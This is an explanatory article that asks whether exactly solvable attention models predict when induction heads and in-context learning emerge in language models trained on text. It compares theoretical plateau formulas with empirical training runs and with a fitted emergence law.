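# Whether solvable models of attention predict when in-context learning emerges in real language models

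## What does it mean for in-context learning to emerge during training?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use information in its prompt to make better predictions, with no change to its weights. If a prompt lists a few English words with their French equivalents and ends with another English word, a capable model gives the French for it. Models lack this ability when training begins and acquire much of it early, often within a short stretch that researchers call a phase change, a phase transition or a transition.

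Theorists have built attention models simple enough to solve exactly, and the solutions give formulas for when a transition occurs and how sudden it is. Judging whether those formulas apply to models trained on ordinary text requires some background on training and attention, and a clear understanding of what researchers measure when they report that in-context learning has emerged.

### Training, loss and attention

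A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. It is measured in nats, and is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half and 4.6 nats if it was one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights by gradient descent, which moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss.

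Training programs periodically save a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Researchers find out when an ability emerged by testing these checkpoints, so the spacing between them limits how precisely they can date it. For *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models on one billion tokens and saved 30 checkpoints of each, most of them near the start. They note that the public OLMo models were unsuitable because the earliest OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when the transition is probably over.

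Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. This vector, the residual stream, begins as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it. A layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Solvable models usually leave out the MLP.

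An attention module consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head then compares the query at position i with the key at position j by taking their dot product, for every j up to and including i. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

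α(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

(Real models also divide the dot products by a constant.) The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at position i. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values and output matrix determine what information it moves. After the last layer, a matrix converts each vector into one number per vocabulary token, called its logit, and another softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

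### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". "Sat" is a fair guess for the next token because it followed "cat" last time. If A stands for "cat" and B for "sat", the sequence is A B ... A, and the guess is B.

Two heads in different layers can produce this guess. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at each position gives nearly all its attention to the position just before. At B, it therefore copies the identity of A into the residual stream, which now encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous token was A. In the later layer, the induction head computes its query at the second A from the token A, and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at B encodes "A came before", which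 matches the query, so B receives most of the attention. The value at B encodes B's identity, and the head's output raises B's logit.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out this circuit by taking apart small models with only attention layers. In their account, the central trick is that the keys come from tokens shifted by one place. The circuit does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works on random sequences that no training text contained, which a stored table of word pairs could not do.

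Two layers are needed because an attention score depends only on the contents of the two positions it connects. In the first layer, the position of B contains no information about the A before it, so a query at the second A cannot single it out. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models without MLPs rely instead on fixed associations, in which token Z becomes more likely if X appeared somewhere earlier and the current token is Y.

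Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a formal version of this intuition in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. For a one-layer transformer to solve the task on sequences of length n, the product of its number of heads, vector dimension and bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision of order log n. The proof uses a communication problem in which one person holds a string of k bits and a second person must name the bit at a position only the second person knows. A one-layer transformer that solved the induction task would let the first person send a message whose length in bits is about the product above, but in general the message must be at least k bits long.

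So a single layer can do the task in principle, but very inefficiently. The theorem covers only the standard architecture. When Olsson and colleagues changed their models so that each key could blend the current token's key with the previous token's, one-layer models developed in-context learning, defined as lower loss late in the text.

### Two things called in-context learning

The term "in-context learning" has two meanings. One is the fall in loss with position. A token deep in a document is easier to predict than one near the top because the model has more text to go on. Olsson and colleagues measure this with an in-context learning score, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A more negative score is better, but many authors flip the sign, as Olsson and colleagues do when they describe their results. With the sign flipped, the score in their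 models rose from under 0.15 nats before the transition to about 0.4 nats after it. A gap of 0.4 nats means that, on geometric average, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

The other meaning of in-context learning is few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on a task that the prompt demonstrates with examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) measured this by giving models ten input-output pairs followed by a new input, and counting correct answers across 19 language tasks.

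Few-shot accuracy and the fall in loss with position can depend on different attention heads. Yin and Steinhardt tested this by switching off selected heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In models above one billion parameters, switching off induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy no more than switching off random heads, as long as a different kind of head that supports few-shot answers was left on. In models of more than 345 million parameters, the fall in loss with position depended more on induction heads than on this other kind, although the difference shrank as models grew.

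Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models that learned much less exact copying than usual but still learned to do more abstract tasks from the prompt. In the study's ordinary model, the sudden jump in the loss-based score reflected copying. A theory that predicts when induction heads form is therefore, at best, a theory of in-context learning as measured by loss. It could be exactly right without predicting when a large model becomes able to translate from examples.

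The loss-based score is a difference between two losses, so it can improve because prediction at the 50th token got worse. Olsson and colleagues saw something like this in small models, where removing most heads other than induction heads improved the score. They suggest that damaging ordinary prediction leaves more errors that context can help correct.

For this reason researchers also measure the heads directly. The prefix-matching score uses a sequence of m random tokens (commonly 50) followed by an exact repeat. At each position i in the second half, an ideal induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which stands at position i − m + 1. The score is the average attention a head gives to that place:

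(1/m) Σ α(i, i − m + 1), for i from m + 1 to 2m

A perfect induction head scores 1. With m = 50, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot score well by exploiting which words usually appear together.

A high prefix-matching score shows only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, meaning that its output must raise the logit of the attended token. A head can show one property more strongly than the other. In a 40-layer model, they found that a head involved in translation between English, French and German scored 0.85 on prefix matching and 0.20 on copying.

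Dating a transition also requires a rule for picking a point on a curve. Aoyama and colleagues fit connected line segments to the prefix-matching score over training and take the point where the first two segments meet as the emergence point. The date depends somewhat on which curve is used. In their models, accuracy on repeated tokens rose a little later than the prefix-matching score, since the correct token can move from last to second in the model's ranking without raising accuracy.

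### Gradient flow and plateaus

Gradient descent moves in discrete steps, which are hard to analyse, so theorists usually study gradient flow, the limit in which the steps become very small. The weights then move continuously in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, at a speed equal to the steepness of the loss. Training becomes a differential equation, which theorists can solve if the model is simple enough. Time in the equation corresponds roughly to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the factor that scales each step.

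A toy case with two weights shows why such a solution is useful. Let u be how strongly a previous-token head writes its information and v be how strongly an induction head uses it. Neither helps without the other, so let the loss be ½(1 − uv)². Under gradient flow, u grows at the rate v(1 − uv) and v at the rate u(1 − uv). If both start at the same small value ε, both rates are tiny, and the loss stays on a plateau, barely changing for a long time. The product uv follows an S-shaped curve that reaches one half at a time very close to ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.01 this is 4.6 units of time, or about 4,600 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. For ε = 0.0001 it is 9.2 units. The climb from 10% to 90% of the final value takes about 2.2 units in both cases, so smaller starting weights delay the rise without slowing it.

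In this example, training starts near a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but moving in some direction would still lower the loss. Barez and colleagues describe theoretical work in which training passes from one saddle point to the next, with a plateau at each. They add that the connection between this work and the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers is not yet settled.

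Plateaus occur in small transformers. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes networks that learned to label an item from two labelled examples in the context. The loss first settled near ln 2 (0.69), with accuracy around 50%. At that stage, the networks had learned to pick at random between the two of the five possible labels that appeared in the context. The loss then dropped sharply as induction circuits formed.

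### What a theory could get right

A formula from a solvable model can be right or wrong about four aspects of the transition in a real training run: when it happens, whether changing a setting makes it happen earlier or later, the order in which the parts form, and how abrupt it is.

The time of emergence is the hardest to predict. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. To predict the training step at which one emerges in a particular run, a forecaster would also need the constant factors, which depend on the learning rate, the starting weights and the data.

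A theorist can make a less demanding prediction by stating only whether the transition comes earlier or later with longer contexts or larger batches. Even this prediction has to specify the unit of training time, because otherwise the theorist could claim success either way. In the runs of Aoyama and colleagues, a longer context made the transition come earlier when they counted weight updates but later when they counted tokens, because each update took in more text.

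Some theories predict the order in which stages of learning occur without specifying when each one happens. Muşat and colleagues prove that the three weights behind their induction head always emerge in one particular order. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) describes four phases in the training of a two-layer model that must learn both fixed word patterns and in-context copying: partial learning of the fixed patterns, a plateau in the learning of the induction head, its sudden emergence, and final convergence. Experimenters can check these predictions by scoring individual heads at successive checkpoints, if the checkpoints are close enough together to separate the stages.

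Abruptness is best measured as the ratio of the length of the rise to the length of the wait before it. In the toy case above, this ratio is about 0.48 for ε = 0.01 and 0.24 for ε = 0.0001. At a constant learning rate, converting gradient-flow time to training steps does not change the ratio, so a theory could be far off about when a transition happens and still be right about how abrupt it is.

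## What do solvable attention models predict about its timing?

In the toy case with two weights, the plateau lengthens with ln(1/ε), where ε is the size of the starting weights. An attention head has three sets of weights, for its queries, keys and values. Theorists often merge the query and key matrices because the output depends only on their product and the algebra is easier. But merging leaves two factors to grow from small values instead of three, which greatly changes the predicted length of the plateau.

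### Two small factors or three

Suppose the product of the two weights in the toy case has to reach a target s instead of 1. If both start at the same small value a0, they stay equal, and a single equation describes their common value a:

da/dt = a(s − a²)

While a is small, the bracket is close to s, so a grows exponentially and doubles every ln(2)/s units of time. The equation has an exact solution, in which the product reaches half its target at

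t = (1/2s) ln(s/a0² − 1) ≈ (1/s) ln(√s/a0)

With s = 1 this gives the toy case's 4.6 and 9.2 units for a0 = 0.01 and 0.0001.

Now let three weights share the work, with loss ½(s − uvw)². The slope for each weight contains the product of the other two, so the common value obeys

da/dt = a²(s − a³)

Early on this is close to da/dt = sa², whose solution is 1/a = 1/a0 − st. The product leaves its plateau near t = 1/(s·a0), when the right-hand side reaches zero. For s = 1, integrating the full equation gives a halfway time of 1/a0 − 0.85, which is about 99 for a0 = 0.01 and about 10,000 for a0 = 0.0001. This hundredfold reduction in the starting weights therefore doubles the wait with two factors and multiplies it by a hundred with three.

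The difference comes from the relative growth rate, the growth rate divided by a. With two factors, this rate is constant during the plateau, but with three it is s·a, so it starts tiny and rises with the weights. In the three-factor case, a takes 50 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.02, 25 for the next doubling, and 12.5 for the one after that.

The climb from 10% to 90% of the target takes about as long with three factors (2.0 time units) as with two (2.2), whatever the starting size a0. With three factors, the ratio of the climb to the wait before it is 0.02 for a0 = 0.01 and 0.0002 for a0 = 0.0001. With two factors, the ratios are 0.48 and 0.24. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a0 = 0.01, the wait would last 4,600 steps in the two-factor model and 99,000 in the three-factor model, and the climb would then take about 2,000 steps in each.

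### Linear attention on a regression task

Both equations appear in an attention model that Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained on in-context linear regression in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*. Each sequence has N pairs (x, y) and then a query x without its y. Each x is a vector of D numbers drawn from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Λ, and y is the dot product of x with a hidden vector w. Because w is new in every sequence, the model has to infer it from the pairs. This is in-context learning as measured by loss, but it involves no induction head, since the model has one layer and copies nothing.

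Linear attention omits the softmax and weights each position by its raw dot product, divided by N. In the merged version, the prediction is a sum over heads of

v · cᵀU x_q

where c is the average of y·x over the pairs in the context, U is the merged key-query matrix, v is a single value weight and x_q is the query. The trainable part is v times U, which makes two factors. In the version with separate keys and queries of rank one, U becomes the product of a key vector and a query vector, which makes three.

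For the merged version, Zhang and colleagues obtain an exact solution when the inputs are "white", meaning that their D components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let z be the sum of the squared value weights over all heads, and let τ be a time constant that plays the part of an inverse learning rate. Then

τ dz/dt = 2z(√D − κz), with κ = 1 + (1 + D)/N

The two-factor equation above implies d(a²)/dt = 2a²(s − a²). This matches the equation for z exactly if a² = κz and s = √D, with time in units of τ. For other covariances, no exact solution covers all of training, but an analysis of early training gives a plateau lasting about (τ/‖Λ²‖) ln(1/w_init), where w_init is the initial size of a layer's weights. The loss then drops once, because training is stationary only at the optimum and at the unstable point where all these weights are zero.

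Separate keys and queries create many more resting places, 2 to the power D as far as the model's input-output behaviour is concerned. Each corresponds to a subset of the principal components of the inputs, the uncorrelated directions along which they vary. Training from small weights visits only D + 1 of them. It starts with no components and adds them one at a time, from the largest variance to the smallest. While a head learns the component with variance λ, its value weight follows

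τ dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³κv⁵, with κ = 1 + (1 + tr(Λ)/λ)/N

where tr(Λ) is the total variance. Taking out a factor of λ³κ turns the right-hand side into λ³κ · v²(1/(λκ) − v³). This is the three-factor equation with target s = 1/(λκ) and a clock that runs λ³κ/τ times as fast. Its waiting time of 1/(s·a0) becomes

t ≈ τ/(λ²a0)

Zhang and colleagues state the dependence on λ, and the dependence on a0 follows from their equation. The scalar model therefore describes the attention model, with some conditions. Zhang and colleagues derive the equation from an ansatz, an assumed form of the solution in which one head at a time lines up with the next component while the others hold still. They support it with derivations near the resting points and with simulations, in which the numerical solution closely tracks the value weights. A randomly initialised head does not start lined up with any component, so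 a0 is an effective starting size that an experimenter cannot read directly from the initialisation settings.

The context length N does not appear in this waiting time because κ cancels. In the merged white case, N appears only inside the logarithm. This makes sense for regression because every pair in the context carries information about w, so a longer context makes the average c more accurate without making it weaker.

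In the paper's main simulation of separate keys and queries, D is 4, N is 31 and the variances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The theory predicts that the loss will plateau at 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 before ending at 0.14, and the simulated plateaus match these levels. The later plateaus last longer, as the λ² in the denominator implies. After m drops, the model performs regression using only the part of each input that lies along the first m components. In-context learning in such a model therefore improves with each drop instead of emerging at a single point.

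When Zhang and colleagues restored the softmax, the loss still dropped once in the merged version and several times in the separate version. Increasing the starting weights shortened every plateau in both linear versions, until the loss decayed smoothly from the first step. Intermediate starting weights gave curves that mixed plateaus with smooth decay, and Zhang and colleagues remark that the curves for induction heads in models trained on text often look like this. A theory that assumes small starting weights may therefore describe real training only loosely.

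The number of drops also depends on head width. Real heads have keys and queries of rank R greater than one, so R key-query pairs share a single value weight. With D = 8, the loss had eight clear plateaus for R = 1, four for R = 2 and two for R = 4. Once a head's value weight has grown, only two factors are still small for each remaining pair in that head, so the plateau before the pair is learned is short. Transformers usually have D/R heads, so this would give about one clear plateau per head.

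### The induction head and the square of the context length

Muşat and colleagues prove that emergence time grows with the square of the context length in a model that does contain an induction head. This quadratic growth has a different cause from the waits described above.

Their sequences have N item-label pairs followed by a repeat of one item, and the model must output that item's label. Items, labels and positions are random vectors. Each label's position vector is a fixed transformation of its item's position vector, so the label can attend to the item before it. The model has two softmax attention layers with one head each, merged key-query matrices, no value matrices and no MLP. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different signals cannot interfere. All weights start at zero, and each training step follows the gradient averaged over all possible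 data.

The model has 28D² weights, or 7,168 for D = 16, but Muşat and colleagues prove that 19 numbers are enough to describe them throughout training. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item and label vectors together leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the average gradient has no preferred direction among them, and a similar argument covers the position vectors. Each block of a weight matrix therefore either stays at zero or remains a multiple of a fixed pattern, such as the identity matrix. Three of the 19 numbers belong to the first layer, twelve to the second and four to the output.

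The step from 19 numbers to three is an observation from training runs, not a theorem. Only three of the numbers grew large, and together they make up the induction head:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does.
- β makes the query attend to the label whose preceding item matches it.
- γ passes the retrieved label to the output.

When the authors held the other 16 at zero, the loss followed almost the same course and fell slightly earlier.

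Muşat and colleagues prove that, under gradient flow, these three numbers emerge in the order γ, β, α. They count a number as having emerged when it first reaches ½. The proof also assumes that all vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other (which requires D to be at least 2N), that no position can attend to itself, and that the query always repeats the last item.

At the start, the query attends evenly to 2N positions, so the right label makes up only 1/(2N) of the average it retrieves. Raising γ makes use of that small share. The gradient on γ is about (1 − γ)/N, so γ reaches ½ after a time of about 0.7N.

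β grows slowly because attention is diluted in both layers. In the first layer, the correct label also spreads its attention evenly, so it records its item's identity at a strength of only about 1/(2N), and raising β by one unit raises the label's attention score by that amount. In the second layer, a small increase in the score of one of the 2N positions raises its share of the attention by about 1/(2N) times the increase. The two effects multiply. With γ close to 1 and α still near zero, β grows at a rate of about 1/(2N²), so it takes a time proportional to N² to emerge.

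How much raising α helps depends on how much the query already uses the match, so α grows about β times as fast as β does. Both start at zero, so α ≈ β²/2 for large N, and α reaches ½ when β is about 1. This adds more time of order N², so the total time remains proportional to N².

None of this depends on the starting weights. In linear attention, a model with all its weights at zero would never learn. Here, uniform attention already puts a little of the correct label into the output, so γ has a nonzero gradient from the first step, and the delay comes from competition among the N pairs. This result requires merging the key and query matrices. If they were separate and both started at zero, neither would receive any gradient, and the starting scale would matter again.

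The definition of emergence is also an early one. When α reaches ½, the last label gives its item only about 1.6 times an even share of attention, and the loss has barely moved. The equations of Muşat and colleagues can be followed further. For large N they reduce to

dβ/dt ≈ e^(β²/2)/(2N²)

so α crosses ½ at about 1.7N², and β runs away at √(2π)·N², or about 2.5N², which is when the loss drops. The paper gives neither constant, but the square of N holds for the drop in loss as well as for the paper's own milestone.

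The proven order needs more care, because it applies to weights and not to the attention patterns that researchers score. The same equations imply an exact relation between the two attention weights:

α + (e^α − 1)/(2N − 2) = β²/2

If N = 100 and the last label gives half its attention to the item before it, this relation makes β about 3.5, and the query gives the right label only about 3% of its attention. Anyone scoring heads at successive checkpoints would then see the previous-token pattern before the induction pattern, even though β crossed ½ before α did. A finding that previous-token heads form first would therefore be compatible with this model.

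The empirical support for emergence time growing with the square of N is narrow. Muşat and colleagues measured emergence times for a range of N in the three-number model, with orthogonal vectors, a start at zero, and a threshold of 0.1 for α and β. The times followed a quadratic curve, which confirms the algebra. They also trained a standard two-layer transformer on sequences of eight pairs, and its weight matrices took on the predicted structure, but they did not use this run to test how emergence time scales with N.

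To apply the formula to text, we have to decide what N means. In the model, N is the number of pairs that compete for the query's attention, which need not grow in proportion to the length of a text window. The authors suggest that burstiness, the tendency of words to recur in clusters, shortens the effective context. The scaling also depends on whether time is measured in updates or tokens. With a fixed number of sequences per update, a wait of order N² in updates is of order N³ in tokens, because each sequence has 2N + 1 tokens. Taken literally, the formula conflicts with results from the text-trained models of Aoyama and colleagues, in which the transition came after fewer updates when the context was longer.

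Gautam Reddy's *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning in an In-Context Classification Task* (2024) had already modelled an induction head with three parameters, by writing down its attention scores directly. Muşat and colleagues point out that these parameters correspond one to one with α, β and γ. Their own work derives the three-parameter form from gradient descent on full weight matrices, except for the step from 19 numbers to three, which they observed but did not derive.

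### Finite training sets and repeated stages

These timing formulas assume an endless supply of fresh sequences. In *Solvable Dynamical Model of In-Context Learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) instead solved the training of a one-layer linear attention model on a fixed set of P prompts, each with its own hidden vector w. To make the equations solvable, they merged the key and query matrices and fixed the value matrix, leaving only the merged matrix trainable. Mainali and Teixeira have an exact solution for a related task with vector outputs.

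With one factor, the scalar model becomes da/dt = s − a. Starting from zero, a reaches half its target after ln 2, or 0.69 time units, with no plateau. In the full solution, each combination of weights also approaches its final value exponentially, at a speed that depends on the training data. So an exactly solvable attention model need not have a sudden transition. The plateaus in the other models come from factors that have to grow together or from competition within a softmax.

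In-context learning may not emerge at all when the training set is finite, so a formula for its timing is useful only if the data are varied enough for it to emerge. With D = 10 and N = 100, training on 10 prompts drove the training loss close to zero while the loss on new prompts rose, because the model had memorised its examples. With 100 prompts, the loss on new prompts fell steadily. In the simplest version of the model, if P is below D² and there is no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), D² − P directions in the space of weights receive no gradient from the data, however long training lasts.

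Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) keep more of the real architecture in *Focus and Dilution*. Their one-layer model has a softmax, separate keys and queries, and trainable embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens). It learns to predict the next token in sequences where each token depends only on the one before it. Each token repeats the previous one with a fixed probability, and is otherwise drawn from a fixed frequency table with one common token and several rare ones.

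Training goes through four stages. The embeddings and output weights grow first, along a single direction set by the token frequencies, while attention stays near its starting values because its gradient vanishes there. The query and key weights then grow exponentially, and every token attends to the most common one. In the third stage, the embeddings of the common and rare tokens shift in opposite directions, which weakens this attention. Finally, the embeddings grow in a new direction that separates the rare tokens from each other, and the cycle can begin again with the next most common token. This last stage requires the rare tokens to differ in frequency. The instability that starts it grows at a rate proportional to the difference, so nearly equal frequencies should mean a long plateau.

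The first two stages each take a time proportional to ln(1/ε), where ε is the starting scale, even though the keys and queries are separate, so the three-factor result doesn't apply to every model with separate keys and queries. In linear regression, a head is useless until its value, key and query have all grown, so all three start small together. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the embeddings and output weights can learn token frequencies while attention is still uniform. By the time attention starts to grow, the weights around it are large, and only the query and key are still small. Wide heads in linear attention have short waits for the same reason. The prediction for a language model therefore depends on what the value and output weights have already learned when the attention pattern begins to form. A model that has already learned word frequencies and common word pairs is probably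 closer to the logarithmic case, unless the values in the head in question are still near zero.

Chen and colleagues trained the same simplified architecture on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on TinyStories, a set of simple stories. Attention first moved towards frequent tokens, such as "the" and spaces, and later away from them. This supports the claim that the stages occur in real text, but only for a model with one layer, and an induction head requires two. Chen and colleagues list the single layer, the single head and the absence of normalisation as limits of their analysis.

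### Predictions that experiments can test

The scale of the initial weights separates these theories most clearly. Making those weights ten times smaller adds about 2.3/s units to the two-factor wait but multiplies the three-factor wait by ten, so an experiment that varied the scale over two or three powers of ten should easily distinguish them. Context length separates the regression models from the induction-head model, but only if the experiment varies the number of competing pairs and not just the number of tokens per update.

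Changing the learning rate does not help distinguish between these models, because under gradient flow doubling it halves the number of steps in both the plateau and the rise. If a run departed from that pattern, it would be evidence against gradient flow itself as a description of the run. In the table, the two regression columns refer to linear attention, and "frequency cycles" refers to the model with focus and dilution.

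| Property | Regression, merged keys and queries | Regression, separate keys and queries | Two-layer induction head | Frequency cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller starting weights (a0) | Wait grows as ln(1/a0) | Wait grows as 1/a0 | Wait stays finite even from zero | Early stages lengthen as ln(1/a0) |
| Doubled learning rate | Half the steps, same abruptness | Half the steps, same abruptness | Half the steps, same abruptness | Half the steps, same abruptness |
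| Longer context (N pairs) | Almost no change in the wait | Almost no change in the wait | Wait grows as N² | No prediction, since the theory assumes a very long context |
| Order of parts | Value and key-query weights grow together | Value, key and query grow together in each head, and high-variance components come first | Weights: output, match, previous-token. Visible attention: previous-token, then match | Embeddings and output weights, then attention, with common tokens first |
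| Number of drops in the loss | One | One per principal component, or about one per head if heads are wide | One large drop after a very small one | Several, in repeated cycles |

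## When do induction heads form in language models trained on text?

Solvable models make predictions about starting weights, context length and the order in which parts form. Testing these predictions requires knowing when induction heads form in models trained on ordinary text, and which settings change the timing. Olsson and colleagues published the first measurements of this timing in 2022. A later empirical formula accounts for much of the variation between small training runs, but the published checkpoints of larger models are often too far apart to show precisely when the heads form.

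### The transition in Anthropic's models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, each trained once. The small ones had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without. A "full-scale" series ran from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. In the small models, the transition in which induction heads form came at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. The paper's general window is 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. Ordinary one-layer models never went through the transition.

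The transition is visible in the training loss as a bump, a short stretch in which the loss falls faster than just before or after. This is surprising because the loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, so learning an ability such as arithmetic would barely change it. Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the bump. The models had become better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times in the paragraph. They had become worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would produce both changes.

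The transition came at similar points in training across model sizes, but the 34 measurements are not independent. Models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so they shared any effect of data order. A second set of small models, trained only on books, also went through the transition.

Stronger evidence than these correlations comes from the change to the keys that let one-layer models develop in-context learning. For each head, Olsson and colleagues replaced the key at position j with a blend of two keys:

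k_j → s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. In two-layer models, this change made the transition come earlier. The blended key does the work of a previous-token head, so the model no longer has to wait for parts in two layers to grow together.

The solvable induction-head model of Muşat and colleagues implies the same direction of change. In that model, the time before the induction head forms grows as N², where N is the number of competing pairs, because the dilution of attention in each layer contributes a factor of N. A key that carried the previous token from the start would remove one of these factors, so the time would grow in proportion to N. The blended-key experiment supports the direction of this change, but it did not vary N and so did not test the scaling.

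The causal evidence comes mostly from small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context learning disappeared. These models essentially add up their heads' contributions, so removing one head shows fairly clearly what it does. This doesn't hold in models with MLPs, where some of the effect may come from MLPs processing the heads' output. Removing one head can also understate its importance if another head does the same job.

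Olsson and colleagues ran no removal experiments on the full-scale models. They had only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model, each at twice the step count of the one before, and those around the transition fall at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens. With so few points, the simultaneous rise of induction heads and in-context learning is weak evidence that one causes the other. Olsson and colleagues also suggest that the two could have a common cause, because the models may be learning to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as just one result. Later removal experiments by Yin and Steinhardt strengthen the case that induction heads contribute to the loss-based score in larger models, but they do not show what caused the original jump.

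### A fitted law for the emergence point

Induction heads can form well before the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, depending on the training setup. In the runs that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with several random seeds, the average emergence point ranged from about 21 million tokens when each update used 16 sequences of 64 tokens to about 430 million when each used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

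Their main experiment used models in the style of GPT-2, trained on English web text from a corpus called CC-100. For a two-layer model with 50 million parameters, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences at a context of 1,024 tokens, and the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens at a batch size of 16. They trained models of 125 million and 350 million parameters in seven configurations each. They also scored six models from Pythia, a public family with many saved checkpoints, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. No induction heads formed at contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and leaving out those runs gave 35 models for the regression. The result was

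U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates before the emergence point, B is the number of sequences per update and C is the context length in tokens.

All the Pythia models used B = 1,024 and C = 2,048. The numerator is about 574,000 and the two factors in the denominator are about 13 and 113, so U is about 390, or about 410 using coefficients with more decimal places. Each update covers 2.1 million tokens, so the emergence point should fall at 0.8 to 0.9 billion tokens.

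No solvable model implies this law. Aoyama and colleagues assumed a power law and fitted its three constants by regression. They trained all their own models with the same learning rate setting, 0.0005, so the law cannot be used to test the solvable models' prediction that doubling the learning rate halves the number of steps.

The law fits well, but the correlation between predicted and observed token counts (r = .986) overstates how well. Both counts contain the product B × C, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million across the models, so even a poor prediction of the number of updates would correlate well once converted to tokens. In a more demanding test, Aoyama and colleagues fit the law on 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. They did this five times, holding out a different seven each time. The held-out R² ranged from 0.77 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect prediction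 and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The law therefore forecasts well for configurations similar to those in the fit.

Model size made almost no difference. Its exponent was −0.003, so a model with a hundred times as many parameters would need about 1% fewer updates. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a hundredfold increase in size could still cut the updates by as much as 45% or raise them by as much as 78%. Either change would be small next to the effects of batch size and context length, but the result does not prove that model size has no effect.

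Even if model size only weakly affects when induction heads form, that constrains the theories. In linear attention with separate keys and queries, the time before the transition is inversely proportional to the effective size of the starting weights. Many initialisation schemes give wider models smaller starting weights, so if real training followed that formula, larger models would tend to have later transitions unless something else compensated. The logarithmic formula is easier to reconcile with the data because it predicts a much smaller shift.

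The exponents also depend on how induction is measured, so a forecast of when it emerges should specify the measure. When Aoyama and colleagues dated the rise by accuracy on repeated tokens instead of the prefix-matching score, the exponents became 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context length. The two measures give similar forecasts at Pythia's settings, where the accuracy formula gives about 450 updates. With batches of 16 sequences of 128 tokens, however, the prefix-matching formula gives about 10,400 updates and the accuracy formula about 48,000.

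### Where the fitted law bends

Batch size does not appear in the solvable models, because gradient flow follows the gradient averaged over all the training data. At a fixed learning rate, they therefore predict the same number of updates before emergence for every batch size. The fitted exponent of 0.37 contradicts this, though perhaps mainly for small batches. At a context of 1,024 tokens, going from 16 to 128 sequences reduced the average emergence point from about 3,200 updates to 970, while going from 128 to 512 reduced it only to about 810.

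Aoyama and colleagues suggest that larger batches lead to an earlier transition by making the gradient more accurate, and that the emergence point becomes constant once extra accuracy stops helping. If so, training with large batches behaves more like gradient flow, which the solvable models assume, and their predictions about batch size are correct in the limit where that assumption holds. The measurement is rough, however, because the checkpoints at this stage were 100 million tokens apart, or about 760 updates at a batch size of 128.

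The effect of context length also weakens at larger values, and the data show this more clearly. At a batch size of 16, going from 64 to 256 tokens cut the number of updates before induction heads formed by a factor of three. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 cut it by only 11%, whereas the fitted exponent implies 35%. Longer contexts also change the data and the difficulty of the task, which complicates any comparison with theory. A law with constant exponents will tend to predict formation too early when batches and contexts are both large.

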